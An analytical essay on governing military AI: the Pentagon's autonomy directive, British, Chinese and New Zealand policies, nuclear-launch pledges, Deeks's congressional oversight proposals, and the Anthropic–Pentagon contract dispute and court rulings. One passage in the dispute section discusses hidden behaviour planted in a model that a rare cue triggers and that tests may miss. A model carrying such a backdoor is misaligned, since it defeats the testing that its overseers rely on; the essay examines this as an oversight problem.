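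The memorandum gives some indication of what the new version will emphasise. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four terms without mentioning the reasons for a system's outputs. Controllability, for example, is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". The example drone could meet that definition with a video link and an off switch. If the Pentagon builds its update around these four terms, it might drop the clause on explainable technology, much as the negotiators in Geneva dropped "explainable" from their draft. The memorandum still requires testing.

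The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite its scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Hegseth announced it on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as its start date. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

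The 2023 directive applies to the whole department, so the new command's weapons would still need senior approval. Under the directive, the military services, the special operations command and the defence agencies design weapons, test them and submit them for review. The combatant commanders, who run operations, must use weapons as approved. The new command would have "service-like authorities", so it might both develop weapons and use them in operations. Unless the update names the new command, as the 2023 version names the special operations command, it will be unclear who has to test its drones and submit them for approval.

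The speed of software updates is a harder problem. Hegseth wants troops, engineers and entrepreneurs to "learn, adapt, and rapidly iterate". Working this way could save lives if, for example, a unit reported that a drone was attacking builders' vans and engineers corrected the fault within days. But if the software changed every week, the people who wanted to use the new version might also decide whether the change was large enough to need approval.

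### Britain, China and New Zealand

Britain's rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover AI throughout the armed forces, including software that only recommends targets, so they would apply to the British equivalent of Maven. Each defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval at a higher level.

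JSP 936 implements five principles from 2022. One of these, "understanding", requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers make this possible. The 2022 policy stated that some machine learning is hard to explain fully and allowed officials to audit either the system or its outputs. Under this approach, as under the American one, test results could be enough for the example drone to pass.

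China has not published a comparable procedure. It has stated its position mainly in papers submitted to the talks in Geneva. In 2018 it described lethal autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, they work without human involvement throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they attack regardless of conditions and targets, and they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 it proposed banning weapons with these features and said autonomous weapons are acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them.

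If the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, it would cover almost nothing. The example drone lacks two of them, because it has a target profile, however faulty, and its network stops learning before launch. Adding an off switch would remove a third. Only the fifth feature has much to do with opacity, and it applies to weapons that keep learning, not to those that are merely impossible to explain. Few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked regardless of the target, so China could support this ban without giving up much military capability.

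New Zealand supports a binding treaty. In 2021 its cabinet decided to seek a ban on autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal and ethical requirements, and regulation of the rest. This is close to the ICRC's position, but it does not separately require explanation. Under such a ban, a commander could not send the example drone into the town if nobody knew its error rate there. An opaque weapon might still be allowed if people could predict its behaviour.

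| State | What people must understand | Who enforces it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The controls and the weapon's limits; explainable technology where appropriate | Pentagon officials | They can refuse approval or discipline staff; the directive sets no penalty |
| Britain | The system or its outputs, well enough for those responsible | Ministry of Defence | It can withhold approval or discipline staff; JSP 936 is not a statute |
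| China | No published standard | Presumably the military leadership | No published procedure |
| New Zealand | How the weapon will behave, well enough to use it lawfully and ethically | The government, since the policy mainly guides its diplomacy | No specific penalty without a treaty and a law |

A soldier who commits a war crime can face trial regardless of these policies. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires Britain, China and New Zealand to review new weapons. But none of the four policies lets a victim go to court over an army's decision to field a weapon that its own staff did not understand.

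New Zealand's laws on other weapons are much stricter. After it joined the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, its parliament made using or possessing them a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. A judge decides whether someone has broken those laws, whereas under JSP 936 the ministry that wants the weapon also decides whether it has followed its own rules.

### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

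In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China have not. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to make the methods, data and documentation behind military AI auditable by their own defence staff. They also promise to test systems throughout their working lives and to train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias.

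Parts of the declaration closely follow Directive 3000.09. For example, endorsing states should check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning. The directive describes tests of updated software in almost exactly the same way. But the declaration is not legally binding and creates no inspectors, so a government could endorse it, change nothing and face no formal consequence.

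A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same month. The summits' texts have become more detailed, and the number of supporters has fallen.

| Summit | Outcome | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Declined |
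| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending | Declined | Declined |

Israel attended the first summit but did not endorse its text, and the hosts did not invite Russia. The Seoul blueprint dealt most directly with opacity, calling for staff to be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI. The Geneva report of September 2026 seems to require less. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that endorsed the 2026 text.

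In 2026, the United States declined to endorse the next document and did not have to withdraw from anything. Voluntary commitments appeal to governments partly because they can back away this easily, so a long list of endorsements is a poor measure of how many states still feel bound by the commitments.

### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not made an equivalent pledge.

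The commitment between Biden and Xi covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. A president could keep to it and still rely on an opaque neural network's report that enemy missiles were on their way. The three Western powers' pledge also covers information, though "control and involvement" could mean as little as an officer passing on the alarm.

Suppose a network searches satellite data for missile launches once a minute and raises a false alarm only once in a million searches. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so it would raise a false alarm about every two years. Nuclear attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would be false, but leaders might have only minutes to find out. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve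 many more missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed the attack either. Petrov's judgement was useful because his reasons for doubting the alarm did not come from the system.

These pledges are also easy to reverse. American guidance issued in October 2024 under National Security Memorandum-25 prohibited using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. In June 2026, NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which seems to have ended the prohibition in that form. NSPM-11 also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex, either of which could restore the prohibition.

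A Senate committee voted the same month to put a similar prohibition into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The measure would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

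### Flexible rules and rules that governments can waive

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to how quickly they spread. The Political Declaration gained more than 50 endorsements in under two years and includes promises about auditing and testing. The expert group in Geneva first met in 2017, and in 2026 it still had to drop its clause on predictability because two governments objected. A voluntary text doesn't need its opponents' agreement, so its supporters can keep the stronger wording.

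Flexible rules also suit a technology that changes quickly. If researchers find a better way to reveal the cues a network relies on, the Pentagon can add it to its testing guidance within months, while a treaty amendment might take years. Other armies can copy the guidance, and a company that wants to sell to several of them has a reason to design for the strictest requirements. Governments can support both voluntary commitments and a treaty. Austria wants a binding treaty, but it endorsed the Political Declaration and helped lead the work that followed.

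Critics reply that these rules are weakest when governments are under most pressure. "Urgent military need" is most likely to arise in a war, when an army has little time for tests and strong reasons to use a drone it does not understand. American policy on landmines shows that such limits can be unstable. President Obama restricted the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. In 2024, Biden approved sending such mines to Ukraine.

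A treaty is harder to leave than a national directive. A member of the 1997 mine ban must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. Even so, Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, over the objections of other members. Treaties can also fail under the pressure of war, but a government that breaks one has to explain itself to other states, whereas a waiver under the US directive needs one official's signature and a report to Congress.

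The critics are right that a rule does little to constrain the person who can waive it, but it can still constrain everyone below that person. Neither a colonel who wants to send the example drone into a town nor the company that built the drone can waive Directive 3000.09. The directive is therefore better protection against a careless programme than against leaders who have decided to take the risk. The Senate committee's bill would help constrain such leaders by writing the senior review into law, so that the Pentagon could not abolish it alone. Congress could also make each waiver expire after a few months, while leaving the test methods in guidance that engineers revise every year.

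## Secrecy, legislatures and suppliers

Congress can limit military AI by law, but to do so well it has to know how the armed forces use the technology and when it fails. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former legal adviser at the National Security Council, argued in a 2025 book that a "double black box" makes this hard to learn. The outer box is secrecy, because governments classify much of what their armies and intelligence agencies do. The inner box is the AI, whose outputs even its designers often cannot explain.

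Secrecy and opaque software together make a strike harder to scrutinize than either does alone. A senator with a security clearance can read the secret file on a strike and still not learn why the software flagged the target, while an engineer who could find out may not have clearance to see the file.

In *The Double Black Box*, a podcast interview (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks says she judges oversight by whether officials act lawfully and competently, justify their decisions and answer for them. People who disagree about whether to build a weapon can still agree on those standards.

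### How each check weakens

Suppose the example drone destroys a builder's van during a classified operation. Government lawyers should have been the first to see the risk. But Deeks expects them to struggle to trace the data behind such systems, especially when a contractor did the training, according to Patel's review of her book (*Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, 2025). She also suspects that agencies often buy a tool before lawyers have influenced its design, which leaves the lawyers to deal with any problems afterwards.

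Even lawyers involved early may not realise what they are approving. Deeks describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers, in three groups with different instructions, to write software that enforced a speed limit. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets on the same driving data. For example, the programmers had to decide whether three seconds of speeding counted, and whether two offences close together were one violation or two. A lawyer who had approved the instruction "enforce the speed limit" would have known nothing about those choices, and a speed limit is much more precise than the rule on proportionality.

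Inspectors general, who investigate their own departments, can usually see classified files, but they often start from a complaint or a known incident. If the report on the van blames a crew's mistake, nobody has a reason to complain about the software. President Trump also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

Congress faces the same problem from further away. Its members may not know how much autonomy a weapon has, whether software contributed to civilian deaths, or whether AI helped write an intelligence report. They therefore can't tell which incidents to investigate. Suppose software errors contribute to 20 mistaken strikes in a year:

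- the military finds out that it hit civilians in half of them: 10
- its reports mention the software in 40% of those: 4
- a committee asks about a quarter of those: 1

These rates are invented, but they show how a committee could examine one case and conclude that software errors are rare. Better methods for explaining neural networks would not help with the other 19, because nobody would think to use them. After the strike on the school in Minab, press reports led members of Congress to ask questions, which is unusual, and the Pentagon still withheld its findings.

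Members of Congress may also prefer not to ask questions. Both parties see AI as central to competition with China, and Deeks accepts that Congress might choose not to act if China were pulling ahead.

Deeks expects least from the courts. Foreign victims of a strike can rarely sue in the United States, and the government can withhold secret evidence. She sees more potential in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and approves some surveillance. If the government used AI to show probable cause, the court's judges could ask how the system reached its result. Deeks thinks the court would demand training data and error rates, but Patel doubts it would unless Congress required their disclosure.

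### Deeks's proposals for Congress

Deeks's main proposal is a framework statute, a law that sets out who must approve a type of decision and whom they must tell. Congress passed several in the 1970s after investigating abuses by the intelligence agencies. Her statute would cover high-risk national security AI, by which she mainly means systems that can kill people or lead to their detention.

Part of Deeks's proposal would follow the law on covert action. Before the CIA starts a covert operation, the president has to sign a written finding that it is necessary and normally has to report it to the intelligence committees. Similarly, the president would personally approve very high-risk uses of AI, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. If this applied to the example drone, a few members of Congress would know that the army was about to use an opaque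 weapon near civilians. They could ask for its error rate in towns while there was still time to stop the mission.

A second part of Deeks's proposal follows the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. It would require a similar notice for certain decisions involving AI. Her case study is an autonomous cyber weapon. Two countries' systems might react to each other as fast as trading programs in a stock market crash and start a conflict before Congress knew anything had happened. A notice after the fact could not prevent the first exchange, but it would let Congress vote on what came next.

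Deeks would also ban AI from nuclear command and control, and create a Joint Committee on AI with members from both chambers. One precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American nuclear programme from 1946 to 1977. Its members and staff acquired expertise, but it also became one of the programme's strongest promoters, and a committee on AI could do the same.

Alan Rozenshtein, the interviewer, objected that all this opens only the outer box, because an official could still tell a committee that a system's error rate was low but that nobody knew why it had chosen a particular target. Deeks conceded that Congress probably can't reach the inner box directly, but suggested two indirect ways. Officials who expect to have to explain a system's choices will want systems that produce explanations. Congress could also cut off funding until a system reached a set level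 of accuracy.

The second way is more promising. Deeks acknowledges that a system's explanations may be made up, so a committee that demanded them might get more convincing inventions. But the Pentagon can measure an error rate, though Congress would need separate figures for different conditions.

### Patel's objections

Faiza Patel, who co-directs a national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, thinks reporting to Congress would improve on current practice. Her main concern is that the laws on covert action and war powers were written for separate, identifiable events. Congress receives a notice when a president decides to arm a rebel group or send troops, but software that supports battlefield command may run continuously.

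If such a system marked 1,000 objects a day and each one required a notice, Congress would receive 365,000 notices a year. If the only notice came when the system entered service, Congress would not learn of later changes, such as the lower scores that Lavender's users reportedly accepted when they ran short of targets. Congress would therefore have to define which events require a notice, such as a new class of target, a lower threshold, a material change to the network or a civilian death.

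Patel also asks what members of Congress should receive. They could get the training data, an inventory of systems, case studies or simulations, but she questions whether they and their staff have the expertise to evaluate any of it. Deeks also wants the Pentagon to explain publicly why it uses AI and how it tests the technology. Patel warns that this could produce boilerplate.

Some of Patel's suggestions rely on material the government already produces. Congress has required officials to review important surveillance court opinions for release, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some secret programmes work. A similar review could cover AI. Patel also proposed publishing summaries of the annual inventories of high-impact AI that a 2024 presidential memorandum required. President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026, so Congress would now probably have to require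 the inventories itself.

Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing for oversight offices inside the agencies. She also points out that chief AI officers have to both promote AI and check it. Separating the two jobs would remove that conflict, but the people doing the checking might then hear less about what their colleagues were building.

### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has moved towards parts of Deeks's plan, mostly through the annual defence bills.

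| Deeks's proposal | Closest measure in 2025 and 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Framework statute for high-risk systems | Writing the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons into law | Approved by a Senate committee |
| | Extending Directive 3000.09 to mission planning | In the House committee's 2027 defence bill |
| Reports to Congress | Reports on waivers of the senior review | Law, in the 2026 defence act |
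| Ban on AI in nuclear command | Ban on AI in decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons | Approved by a Senate committee |
| | Ban on AI choosing nuclear targets | Separate bill by Senator Gillibrand |

None of these measures would create a joint committee, or require the president to approve a use of AI personally or to notify Congress when AI contributes to hostilities. The 2026 act also required the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models, so Congress could eventually ask for better figures.

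The reporting requirement already in law has a serious gap. If the Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous, the weapon needs no senior review, so there is no waiver to report. A committee that received no reports could not tell whether the Pentagon had been cautious or had classed weapons as semi-autonomous for convenience. The committee would learn more from a list of every weapon with an autonomous mode, including those that crews have orders not to use.

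### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Deeks also considers checks from outside government, including allies and technology companies. An ally that fights alongside the United States may learn how American systems work and refuse to cooperate if it has legal doubts. Patel thought companies were unlikely to restrain the government, because they were pressing it to adopt AI and warning against regulation. After employees protested in 2018, Google let its contract for Project Maven lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

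A year later Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to remove two limits from its terms for the Pentagon. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the military did with Claude. They also did not prohibit the military from using Claude in decision-support systems.

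In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not give up two of them. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

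Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

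In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the Pentagon's reasons. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also accused the company of demanding a role in approving operations. He later said that in December its leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. If they did, the objection is strong, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

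Anthropic replied that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Claude does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government offered no evidence against this and largely dropped the claim about remote access. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a model beforehand.

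Each side was using Claude's opacity against the other. Anthropic argued that Claude was too unreliable to control weapons, while the Pentagon argued that it could not check what Anthropic had put into Claude. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the worry about a remote "kill switch" at a May hearing but raised another, that "the model is unpredictable".

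The Pentagon's worry is technically reasonable, since tests can easily miss behaviour that only a rare cue triggers, whether it arose by accident or a supplier planted it. But this is true of every large language model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. The argument is also awkward for a military that wants to put AI in weapons, because if tests can't rule out hidden behaviour in a model, they can't rule it out in an autonomous weapon either. Anthropic's position has some of the same tension. The company relied on the Pentagon's tests as protection against sabotage while arguing that Claude wasn't ready for autonomous warfare.

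### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, with opposite results.

| | District court, California | Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on the risk that "an adversary" sabotages military systems | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
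| Main reasoning | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no basis to expect sabotage | A supplier's control over its product can be a risk even without hostile intent |

In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the same limits were in force. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

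The 2010 provision also requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees and to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe any alternatives he had considered. Deeks's proposals rely heavily on notices of this kind, so her statute would need to specify what they must contain.

The appeals court gave the Pentagon more deference. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the dispute depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully controlling something, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deception by "nefarious actors". She warned that under the majority's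 reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Because the laws differ, the California ruling did not settle the other case. Michael insisted in September that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. A government lawyer said the Pentagon planned to finish removing the company's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is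 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should decide what a model may do

A supplier knows things about its model that its customers don't. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that Anthropic's proposals were based on its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing military operations. Aircraft manufacturers similarly state how fast an aircraft can safely fly. An air force may exceed that speed in an emergency, but it should still ask what the limit is.

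The argument from reliability supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Engineers have no special authority on that second point, which is a political and legal judgement. The argument from reliability also weakens as models improve, so a limit based on it needs regular review.

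A supplier knows much less about how the military uses its product than about the product itself. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The company can study how the model works (the inner black box), but secrecy keeps it from seeing how the military uses the model (the outer one). A congressional committee may have the reverse problem.

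The case for leaving the decision to the government is mainly democratic. Voters can remove a president but not the directors of a company. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander who relied on five of them might have to follow five different policies on the use of force. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses because of the uncertainty this creates. The Pentagon has said it has no plans to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Blocks Pentagon's Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk*, but the Pentagon's lawyer told the appeals court that Anthropic might add new limits later.

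Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to end a contract, but a much weaker reason to stop other military contractors from dealing with the company at all. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and OpenAI soon signed a deal of its own, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A company's refusal to sell is not a veto as long as the government can buy a comparable model elsewhere, though it would come much closer to one if no other company could supply what the military needed.

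Suppliers are also a poor check because militaries can easily switch between them. A supplier's refusal can delay a use of AI, but can't prevent it if a competitor is willing to support it. Palantir, for example, offers to adapt its software to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within legal bounds.

"All lawful uses" is not a sufficient standard either. Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum error rate, so the new term lets the department that wants to use the weapon decide whether it is reliable enough. Elected governments, including their legislatures, should decide military policy, and Congress had not decided this question when Hegseth and Amodei were arguing about it.

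Congress could use what suppliers know without giving them a veto. It could require each supplier to tell the Pentagon in writing where its model is unreliable, and require the Pentagon to inform the relevant committees whenever it overrides such a warning. The committees would then learn about risky uses before an accident, from people who understand the software. The law would also have to protect suppliers that give warnings. If the September ruling stands, a supplier that turns its doubts into a contractual limit risks exclusion from military work, so it may prefer not to put them in writing.
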